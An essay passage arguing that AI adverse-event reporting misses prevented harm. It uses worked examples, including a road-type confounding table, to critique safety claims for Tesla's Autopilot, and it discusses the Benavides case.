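Adverse event reports don't capture the harm that AI prevents, such as when a chatbot talks someone out of harming themselves or a car brakes in time. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend systems for reporting adverse events so that governments can learn what harm AI does in practice. They also want policy to balance benefits against risks, but these reports provide evidence only about the risks. Abraham and colleagues similarly argue that incident databases don't give governments, companies and the public a way to weigh AI's benefits against its risks.

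Adding up case grades therefore can't show whether a product does more harm than good. If 100 people a year in a group of drivers would die in crashes, and a new driver-assistance system prevented 30 of these deaths but caused 10 others, 80 people would die. Even assessors who judged every case correctly would find the 10 deaths the system caused and none of the 30 it prevented. Only a comparison of total deaths with and without the system would show the net saving of 20 lives.

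Claims about prevented harm need as much scrutiny as claims about harm. The court order in the Benavides case quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that about half a million people would have been saved if Autopilot had been universally available. It also mentions a report on Tesla's website that purported to show its cars were far safer with Autopilot than without it. Such comparisons can mislead if drivers use the system mostly on safer roads.

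Suppose there is 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 3 per million on other roads, and the system changes neither rate. Motorways account for 90 per cent of the miles driven with the system, but only 40 per cent of the miles driven without it.

| | Calculation | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| With the system | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 | 1.2 |
| Without the system | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 | 2.2 |

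The system appears to prevent 45 per cent of crashes, although it prevents none. Researchers could make a fair comparison by looking at each type of road separately, or by assigning the system to drivers at random.

In its brief for Tesla, the Chamber of Commerce argues that large verdicts will discourage companies from developing technology that could save countless lives. This is a serious argument about how much companies should have to pay, but it has no bearing on whether Autopilot contributed to the crash in Key Largo, just as a drug that saves thousands of patients may still have caused one patient's liver failure.
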